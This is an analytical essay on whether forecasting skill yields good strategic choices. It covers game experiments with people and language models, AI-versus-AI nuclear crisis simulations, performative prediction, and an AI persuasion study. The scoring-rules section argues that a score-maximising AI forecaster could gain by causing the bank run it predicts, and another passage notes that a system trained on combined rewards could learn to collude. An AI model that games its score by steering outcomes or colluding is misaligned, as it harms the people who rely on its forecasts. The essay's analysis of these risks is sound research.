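The tester knows q exactly only if the opponent follows a script. With other opponents, the tester can use the move the opponent made in place of q. Over many rounds the average response loss is still correct, but the prediction loss also includes loss caused by randomness in the opponent's moves. In the two-site game, a defender who perfectly forecasts an equilibrium attacker's probabilities still scores 0.75 less per round than someone who knew each move in advance. The tester would record that whole difference as prediction loss, although no forecaster could have avoided it.

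The formula also assumes that a move affects only the current round. Suppose the coordination game lasts ten rounds. A player who always goes along earns 70. If insisting for two rounds would persuade the other player to give in for the remaining eight, insisting earns 80. Under the formula, the insistent player would still have a response loss of 14 for the first two rounds. Whether those rounds were a mistake depends on how the other player reacts to insistence, which a forecast of that player's next move doesn't include.

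Testers can avoid the problem by changing opponents after every round or by using a scripted opponent that ignores what the player does. Either change also prevents the test from measuring the player's influence on its opponent.

### What people do with their own forecasts

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) paid students both for playing a game and for predicting their partner's moves. In the main experiment, 28 undergraduates each played the game 60 times with one fixed partner. Both players chose green or red, and their choices determined how they split eight points, worth 5 cents each. Before choosing, each player wrote down the probability that the partner would choose each colour, and earned 10 cents × (1 − Brier score) for the prediction.

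The students' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs in about three quarters of the 1,680 choices, compared with half for random play. Nyarko and Schotter also tried replacing the stated beliefs with either how often the partner had played each move in the past or the partner's last move. Each substitute matched only about 55% of choices, so the students evidently reported what they really believed.

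Their forecasts were poor, however, so responding faithfully to them was of little use. The students earned an average of $4.26 out of a possible $6.00 for their forecasts, which implies a Brier score of 0.29. Writing 50% every time would have earned $4.50, and using the partner's past frequencies would have earned $4.43. A player in equilibrium chooses green 40% of the time, so there was little to predict, but the students' stated probabilities swung widely from round to round.

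Past frequencies predicted moves more accurately than the stated beliefs did, but the beliefs were slightly more useful for choosing a move. Best responses to the beliefs would have earned 4.19 points a round, compared with 4.15 for best responses to past frequencies.

People are less consistent when the games are harder. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 different games once each, with three options per player. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds for random choice. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions, and they seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when forecasting than when playing. A test of forecasts alone would therefore have overrated them as players. Carelessness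 does not seem to explain the mismatch, because in an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) allowed for random errors and still rejected the idea that people act on their stated beliefs.

*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (2009) reports a higher best-response rate than *Stated Beliefs*, 67.2%, also with three options per player. That is about half of the distance from random choice to perfect consistency, the same as in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, while Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects covered only about 30% of it. Some of the 2009 games were constant-sum, like Nyarko and Schotter's. The opponent's incentives may be easier to work out in such games, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

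### Language models in simple games

The best-known early test of language models used the coordination game above. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had models play two-option games for ten rounds against one another and against simple scripted strategies. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, it kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner that alternated between the two. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's moves, it could detect the alternation, so much of its loss came from failing to act on what it could predict. Asking it to predict before choosing improved its coordination. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are not a guide to current systems.

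Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, come close to measuring the two losses directly. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in repeated two-option games against opponents that chose each option with a fixed probability. They asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from a model's internal activity just before it moved.

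If the models had best-responded to the beliefs the probe decoded, they would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games. Llama would have recovered 96.2% of the gap between its own play and the best possible play, so by this measure about 96% of its shortfall was response loss and 4% was prediction loss. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the beliefs the models stated in words.

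Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the response loss. A probe can find information that is present in a model but plays no part in its decision. In this game, a probe trained on only the record of moves did almost as well, so the models may just have retained that record. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. Their instructions warned that players might adapt. The opponents never did, but a model that acted on the warning might have given up points to influence them.

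Newer models that can reason before they answer look more consistent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller open models. In one of its games, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player whose number is two below the opponent's gets 24 extra points, and a player whose number is one below gets 8. A player who ignores the opponent names 70. A player who expects 70 names 68, a player who expects 68 names 66, and so on, so the number shows how many steps ahead the player has reasoned.

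When the instructions described how far ahead the opponent reasoned, the models' moves almost always fitted the beliefs in their written reasoning. Three of the four models named the correct number in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, usually because it stopped reasoning one step short. It mispredicted the opponent's number but replied correctly to the number it expected.

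In a second version, the models received no description and had to work out the opponent's habits from 30 past moves, some of them random. Accuracy fell sharply in some games. In the number game, the most sophisticated opponent usually named 52. The models identified this habit almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they named 70, when Zhang and Sarkar counted 50 as the correct answer.

The models' choice of 70 was better than naming 50, even though it looks like a clear failure of response. Under the formula that generated the past moves, this opponent names 52 only about 76% of the time. If its next move is equally noisy, naming 50 earns 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68 points on average, while naming 70 earns 70 for certain.

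The same problem affects a bargaining game in which the models' accuracy was below 3%. Against an opponent who reasons one step ahead, the "correct" demand of 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. So the low scores are weak evidence that the models can't learn from an opponent's record. To judge a response fairly, a tester must compare the payoffs of different actions using the player's full set of probabilities, not just the move it thinks most likely.

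How much prediction matters also depends on the opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model facing an opponent that moved at random identified the opponent's type only 26% of the time, yet made the best move with probability 0.87. The model tended to defect when uncertain, and constant defection was the best reply to random play. Recognising the opponent mattered against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. The model learned to cooperate when it identified tit-for-tat correctly, but it misidentified the opponent in almost half of the rounds.

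### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne used the forecast-then-act design in a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast its rival's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

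Payne gave each action a numerical value to measure forecasting errors, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. All-out nuclear war, for example, counts as 1,000, and the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450. In the table, a positive bias means that rivals escalated further than the model forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more | Wins against other models |
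|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 4 of 12 |

The better forecasters won more games, and Payne suggests that Claude's forecasting helped it win. But with only three models, the rankings by forecasting and by wins would match by chance one time in six, and the results changed when games had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

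Average error also gives little weight to decisive turns. In one 12-turn crisis, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and forecast a nuclear demonstration by GPT-5.2, valued at 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, valued at 850, and won. That 600-point miss adds only about three points to Claude's average error over roughly 190 forecasts.

It is unclear from the forecast errors why GPT-5.2 lost when there was no deadline. Payne writes that it "precisely forecast opponent aggression" and chose restraint anyway, which would mean it lost because of how it responded, not what it predicted. But in the table, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals overall and made more severe underestimates than either of the other models, which suggests it lost because it predicted poorly.

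Separating the two would require a payoff for every turn, and the obvious choice, territory gained that turn, would be misleading. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, so almost any restraint would count as a mistake, whatever the model had forecast. Restraint can also prepare a later surprise. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted cautiously for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned this, but a turn-by-turn score would have penalized it for the caution that made the surprise possible.

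### Copies and familiar games

A model that plays against a copy of itself can forecast well by predicting what it would do in the other's place. Three of Payne's games matched a model against itself. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. A forecaster that assumed every rival was like itself could have done well in both games and then failed when GPT-5.2 played Claude. Payne found signs of this assumption in GPT-5.2, which attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control. Payne thinks the habit was deliberate.

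As a baseline, evaluators can record the moves a model would make in its rival's position and score them as forecasts of the rival's moves. If the model's actual forecasts are no more accurate than this baseline, the test has not shown that the model understands other players. Evaluators should also report results separately for copies of the model, other models, people and scripted opponents, because a good average could hide a failure against any one of them.

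A model may also remember the standard answers to well-known games, since the prisoner's dilemma and the usual coordination games appear throughout the economics literature. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that found signs of this. In one, performance dropped sharply when researchers replaced named games with randomly generated payoffs. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer right.

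Zhang and Sarkar's number game modifies a well-known one, using new numbers and bonuses that make the published solution wrong. They also built a new five-player game in which the right answer moves up and down as players reason further ahead, so a model can't find it by repeatedly subtracting the same amount. When told how far ahead their opponents reasoned, the models did somewhat worse in the new game than in the modified one. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, and Gemma's fell from 89% to 71%. Memory of the published game therefore seems unlikely to explain most of their success, although this comparison doesn't include the original game.

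### Paying for forecasts and asking for them

Rewarding a player for both its moves and its forecasts can distort both. For example, a cautious player who gambles on its own preferred option in the coordination game can hedge by overstating the chance that the other player will refuse, so that it collects a forecasting reward if the gamble fails. A tester can prevent this by drawing lots after each round to decide which of the two tasks to reward, so that one reward can never make up for the loss of the other.

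Players may also change their moves to make each other easier to predict. In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, each pair of students divided eight points regardless of their moves, so they could have followed a fixed sequence without reducing their combined game earnings, and each could have earned the maximum forecasting reward of $6.00. Nyarko and Schotter kept this reward small relative to average game earnings of about $15 to discourage such collusion, and found no sign of it. An AI system trained on the sum of its game and forecasting scores would have the same incentive, and far more rounds in which to discover it.

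Even without a reward, being asked for a forecast may change how someone plays. Nyarko and Schotter repeated their experiment with 26 students who made no forecasts, and concluded that these students' choices did not differ significantly from those of players who did. But when they tested whether asking had changed how past moves influenced choices, their two statistical models gave p-values of 0.063 and 0.0145. The second is below the usual 0.05 threshold for a significant difference, although their text treats it as showing none.

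Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking players to predict their opponent's moves had mostly insignificant effects on play in one-off games. But Rutström and Wilcox (2008) showed in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* that asking can change play in a repeated game of matching pennies with unequal prizes. It affected only players whose own possible payoffs were very unequal, perhaps because they otherwise focused on the large prize and thought less about the opponent.

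Language models are probably more susceptible, because a written forecast becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next move. When Sobotka and colleagues put a model's decoded beliefs into its instructions, its choices changed a great deal, but its payoffs did not reliably improve. Payne's design links forecast and action even more closely. Each model received its own forecast before acting and had to explain in writing how its action related to that forecast. This may have made the models more consistent.

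Asking an AI model for a forecast may change the move it makes. A tester can measure this effect by saving the game at a given turn and running the same model from that point many times, asking for a forecast in half of the runs and only for a move in the other half, which is impossible with people. If the moves differ between the two halves, the forecast request has changed the play. The tester can then calculate the response loss from the moves made without a request, using the forecasts from the other runs as the model's beliefs.

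## Forecasts and actions that change the outcome

Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to choose questions whose answers don't depend on the forecaster. But a published forecast can change what people do, which affects both whether the forecast is right and what its score means.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to them. Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast makes her lead look safe, some supporters stay at home, and she loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 56% produces a result of 53%. If the pollster publishes 53% instead, fewer supporters stay at home and she gets 54.5%, so the corrected forecast is wrong too, and it seems that any further correction would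 also be wrong.

But a forecast of 54% would be exactly right, since she would then lose two points and finish on 54%. A forecast that stays correct after people react to it is called a fixed point. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that such forecasts can exist for markets, and Herbert Simon showed the same for elections in a paper published that year.

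Both papers rely on a theorem from topology, but the election example needs only a simple argument. A forecast of 0% would be too low, because she would get 81%, and a forecast of 100% would be too high, because she would get 31%. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between must match the result it produces.

The pollster doesn't have to reach that point by repeated correction. If the candidate lost 1.5 points for every point of forecast lead, successive corrections would swing further apart (56%, 47%, 60.5%, 40.25%), but a forecast of 52.4% would be right. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) argued that a critic had missed this by assuming that their result depended on the corrections converging.

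Finding the right forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. For example, polls may draw voters towards the leading party or the trailing one, but published studies disagree about how strong these effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

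### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Some situations have more than one fixed point. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, many rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90%.

Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if published. Over 100 similar banks, the newspaper would see about 10 runs if it always published the low forecast and about 90 if it always published the high one. Either way, it would be perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Anyone who judged the newspaper by its score would rate the harmful forecast as highly as the harmless one, and might take the 90 runs as evidence of foresight.

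A useful warning can also get a very bad score. Suppose instead that a forecast of 50% or higher prompts the government to guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance of a run from 90% to 10%. A forecast of 90% would then save most of the banks but have an expected Brier score of 0.73. No forecast can match the actual chance here, because the chance is 90% if the forecast is below 50% and 10% otherwise. Such jumps are common in practice, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

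Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, extends Foster and Vohra's result on randomised calibration to forecasts that cause jumps like this, but shows that forecasts calibrated this way can be very poor. For example, the newspaper could choose at random between 49% and 50% for each bank. About half the banks would suffer runs, so a chart that grouped the two forecasts together would show almost perfect calibration. If the newspaper always published 50%, its forecasts would look badly calibrated, but only about 10 banks in 100 would suffer runs.

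### Stable forecasts and better results

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem its modern mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the chance of the event. In their example, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it thinks are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome can aim for a stable forecast or an optimal one. A stable forecast has the lowest expected error on the outcomes it produces, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it after seeing them. An optimal forecast has the lowest expected error when each possible forecast is judged against the outcomes it would itself produce. Both are defined only by the forecaster's error, so neither is necessarily best for the people affected.

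Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 20% plus one fifth of whatever the bank forecasts. The table compares three forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance of default it produces | Expected Brier score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | Fewest defaults |
| 17% | 23% | 0.183 | Optimal |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 | Stable |

The stable forecast is the only accurate one, but the optimal forecast has a better score. The optimal forecast understates the risk by about six points, which leads to a lower interest rate and makes repayment more likely and therefore easier to predict. The forecast of 0% leads to the fewest defaults but has the worst score of the three.

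Retraining a model on new data tends to lead to the stable forecast. If the bank starts at 20%, 24% of such borrowers will default, and the bank will raise its forecast to 24%. The next group's default rate will be 24.8%, and the forecasts will gradually approach 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if outcomes are not too sensitive to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in some problems the only stable forecast has the highest expected error of any forecast. In the bank-run example, the result depends on the starting point. If the model's first forecast were 60%, runs would occur at 90% of the banks, and retraining would lead to the harmful forecast.

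### What scoring rules reward

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no such effect, and that a 1956 paper stated this assumption explicitly.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. In their version of the bank run, depositors react gradually. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a run is

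p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points because each makes one of the brackets zero. The table also includes the best-scoring forecast at each end of the scale.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes a run almost as likely as it can be, and near-certain events are easier to predict. A forecaster with influence can therefore score better by making an event more certain. An AI system that cared only about its score would have a reason to cause the run, even if it had no wish to harm the bank.

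Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the scale. In their simulations, which used simple, invented reactions to forecasts, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the error as small as desired, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might earn millions of dollars for a good forecast near two thirds and a few cents for one near a half. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can remove the error in general.

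Training a forecaster by adjusting each forecast towards the outcome that followed, while treating that outcome as given, tends to lead to fixed points. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high score, can instead favour forecasts that score well by changing the event. Fixed points are honest but can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it may be safest to use a system that finds them only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

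### When a forecaster becomes influential

These problems mostly don't arise in tournaments, because depositors don't read a bot's submission before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Tournament scores therefore give no evidence of how a system would behave if its forecasts could influence the outcome.

The problems become serious when people who can affect an event see the forecast and act on it. A newspaper might publish a system's forecasts, or an investment fund might trade on them heavily enough to move prices. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could have a similar effect by giving everyone who asks about a bank the same answer. In their survey of AI forecasting, Xu and colleagues list how to handle feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an unsolved problem.

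A good score can't show how much of an influential forecaster's success comes from foresight. To find out, a tester would need to compare cases in which people saw the forecast with similar cases in which they didn't. If the newspaper published its 90% forecasts for a random half of the banks, and runs were much rarer at the other half, then publishing them would have caused many of the runs.

### A direct test of persuasion

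Influencing others on purpose is a separate skill from forecasting, and it needs its own test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports the largest recent test comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

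In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without knowing which. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and were instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

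The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
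|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the AI's leads is plausibly due to chance. In the two experiments with online workers and debaters, no individual did better than the AI average after adjusting for luck.

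Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

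In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures, but the ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The absolute difference of 14.7 pence is much more precise (11.3 to 18.1).

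The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

The AI's advantage appeared in every experiment, which is a form of replication, but the same team ran them all on the same kind of platform. Anyone can rerun the statistics from the published data, but only 24 example transcripts are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the conversations.

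The conditions also favored the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers were presumably more used to persuading people by talking than by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, politicians, or people the audience already knows and trusts might do better. The study also provides little evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, since the most anyone gave up was £1.

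### Commitments, coalitions and reputation

The persuaders in these experiments could only use words. A government can also change what its neighbour stands to gain or lose. Suppose the neighbour gains 5 from keeping troops in the border region and would lose 8 from sanctions. It should withdraw if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 5/8, or about 63%. If it knows that sanctions would also hurt the government imposing them, it may doubt the threat, however well the government argues. A law that imposed sanctions automatically on a fixed date would be more convincing, because it would make backing down harder. To make a commitment like this, a government has to judge which of its own options to give up. The persuaders had no such options, so they never had to make that judgment.

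Building a coalition also takes more than persuading its members one at a time. Suppose the sanctions work only if three trading partners all join. Each partner gains 1 if all three do, but loses 2 if it joins and either of the others stays out. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance that both others will join is above two thirds. If each partner thinks the other two will decide independently, each with an 80% chance of joining, it puts the chance that both will join at only 64%, so all three stay out. More arguments for sanctions might not help, but an agreement that takes effect only when all three have signed would remove the risk. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in individual opinions, so their results don't show whether an AI system would think of such an agreement or could get the partners to sign it.

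Reputation hardly mattered in the experiments, because a persuader had little to lose by making a false claim to a stranger. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. *Artificial Influence* (2023) says AI systems might be more persuasive than people partly because they lack human-like concern for reputation. That may be an advantage in a single conversation, but not in a long dispute in which the neighbour can check each claim and remember each bluff. If exposed bluffs lead the neighbour to put the chance that the government will carry out its next threat at 50% instead of 80%, the threat will no longer work, even if the government means it.

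## Whether people who forecast well also decide well

The fourth premise, that anticipation largely determines good strategic choice or at least reliably indicates it, is easiest to test on people, whom psychologists and economists have studied for decades. Good forecasters might share traits with good decision-makers, their own decisions might turn out better, or decision-makers might choose better when somebody gives them a better forecast. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, an analyst could be bright and open-minded but run her own finances badly and work for a ministry that never reads her reports.

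### What good forecasters have in common

The best evidence on forecasters' traits comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. For *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the project's forecasters over two years. All had degrees, and as a group they scored well above average on intelligence tests. They chose from 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012, and answered 121 on average.

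Differences in skill between forecasters lasted. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The two groups' accuracy stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. The table shows what correlated with accuracy.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revising forecasts more often | 0.49 |
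| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views | 0.10 |

Mellers and colleagues assigned the teams and the training at random, so teams and training probably did make people more accurate. The 0.49 for revising is harder to interpret, because each person's score was an average over all their forecasts on a question, and later forecasts draw on newer information. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the link with revising disappeared, while the other links remained strong. Much of the 0.49 therefore reflects newer information, although going back to look for it is a useful habit. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2023 study of business forecasts by Kapoor and Wilde, in which people who updated their beliefs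 on new information also had better foresight.

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Adding working conditions and habits raised the correlation to 0.64 and the share to about 41%. The traits most likely to help with other decisions therefore explain only a small part of forecasting skill within this able group, though they might explain more in the general population, where people differ more.

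### Superforecasters on other judgment tasks

Two years later, several of the same researchers ran two online surveys to test whether superforecasters also do well at other kinds of judgment (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*). The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

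Some questions required people to combine a test result with a base rate. In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without the disease. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer, though many people give a much higher answer.

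| Share answering correctly | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer after a positive test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turning down a useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |

The question about the useless test comes closest to a practical decision. A patient has an 80% chance of one disease, and the test can only tell two less likely diseases apart, so the doctor would give the same treatment whatever the result. Superforecasters recognized that the test was useless far more often than undergraduates did, but they weren't clearly better than the other forecasters.

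Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score. This score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. They conclude that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had supposed.

Those correlations probably overstate how much a forecasting score would reveal about most people, because they come from comparing the top 2% of forecasters with students half their age. Superforecasters also had years of practice in teams, whereas the other forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. The individual skills were only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.20. The questions were all hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by choosing badly, and nobody had to devise an option or deal with an opponent.

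### Decision skills and life outcomes

*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) tested whether good decision-makers fare better in life. People from varied backgrounds completed a set of decision tasks, and their results were combined into one score. Some tasks tested whether a person's choices changed with the wording of a problem, or whether they would keep eating a dessert they no longer wanted because they had paid for it. Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced in the past ten years.

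People who scored higher on a test of decision-making competence reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, according to *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a reference page on the test, so scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in reported outcomes. Luck also affects how decisions turn out, which limits how high the correlation could be.

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) later looked at each outcome separately for 360 of these participants, all from the Pittsburgh area, in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*. The higher-scoring half were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes. Higher scores were still associated with fewer evictions, foreclosures and speeding tickets after the researchers adjusted for age and social status. One exception was that higher scorers were more likely to have owed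 over $5,000 on a credit card, perhaps because banks lend more to people with better jobs.

Social status is a serious alternative explanation for the overall result. People of lower status had much lower scores on the decision tasks (a correlation of −0.52), and they also face harder choices and have less money to recover from mistakes. Controlling for status weakened the link between scores and outcomes but did not remove it. The outcomes were also self-reported, and Parker and colleagues would like some of them checked against other records.

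This test barely measures forecasting, which is the bigger problem for the fourth premise. One of its tasks checks calibration, but on facts, by asking people whether a statement such as "Alcohol causes dehydration" is true and how sure they are. The other tasks have little to do with predicting events, so the 0.29 is evidence that people who do well on decision tasks have fewer troubles, but very little evidence about people with good Brier scores.

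Intelligence could connect the two skills, and a rough calculation shows how strong that connection might be. Scores on Raven's matrices, a pattern-recognition test of intelligence, had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy in the forecasting tournament and 0.61 with the decision score. If intelligence were the only thing the two skills had in common, the expected correlation between them would be

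0.23 × 0.61 ≈ 0.14

The better forecaster of two people would then be the better decision-maker only about 54% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different people and different versions of the Raven's test. Any other traits that help with both forecasting and deciding would raise it. *Decision-making competence* argues that good decisions may also draw on motivation, emotional control and experience. Of these, at least motivation seems to help forecasters too, judging by the hours the best of them put in.

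### Firms that misjudge the economy

Companies offer a more direct test, because they make forecasts, act on them and publish the results. In *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy* (2020), Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues used 25 years of a Japanese government survey that asks listed companies how fast the economy will grow. They matched the answers with the accounts of about 1,000 firms. Every firm was forecasting the same thing, so firms with stable sales had no built-in advantage over those with volatile sales.

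The 2018 working version reports that when a firm's forecast of economic growth was one percentage point higher than usual, its employment grew by about 0.2 points more over the following year and its investment by about 2.5 points more. An additional percentage point of forecast error, in either direction, was associated with about 8% lower profit and 0.54% lower productivity.

Well-managed firms might forecast well and also earn more for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. Tanaka and colleagues therefore compared each firm with itself in other years and adjusted for conditions that affected all firms in a given year, so firms that were always excellent at both would not produce the result. They also checked each firm's average error over the five years before the latest forecast, which should reflect lasting management quality better than one year's error. Only the latest error predicted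 profit. Errors in forecasts for the following year had no clear relationship with current profit, so low profits don't seem to have caused bad forecasts. The effects were also strongest in firms that depended most on the economy, as one would expect if the forecasts mattered.

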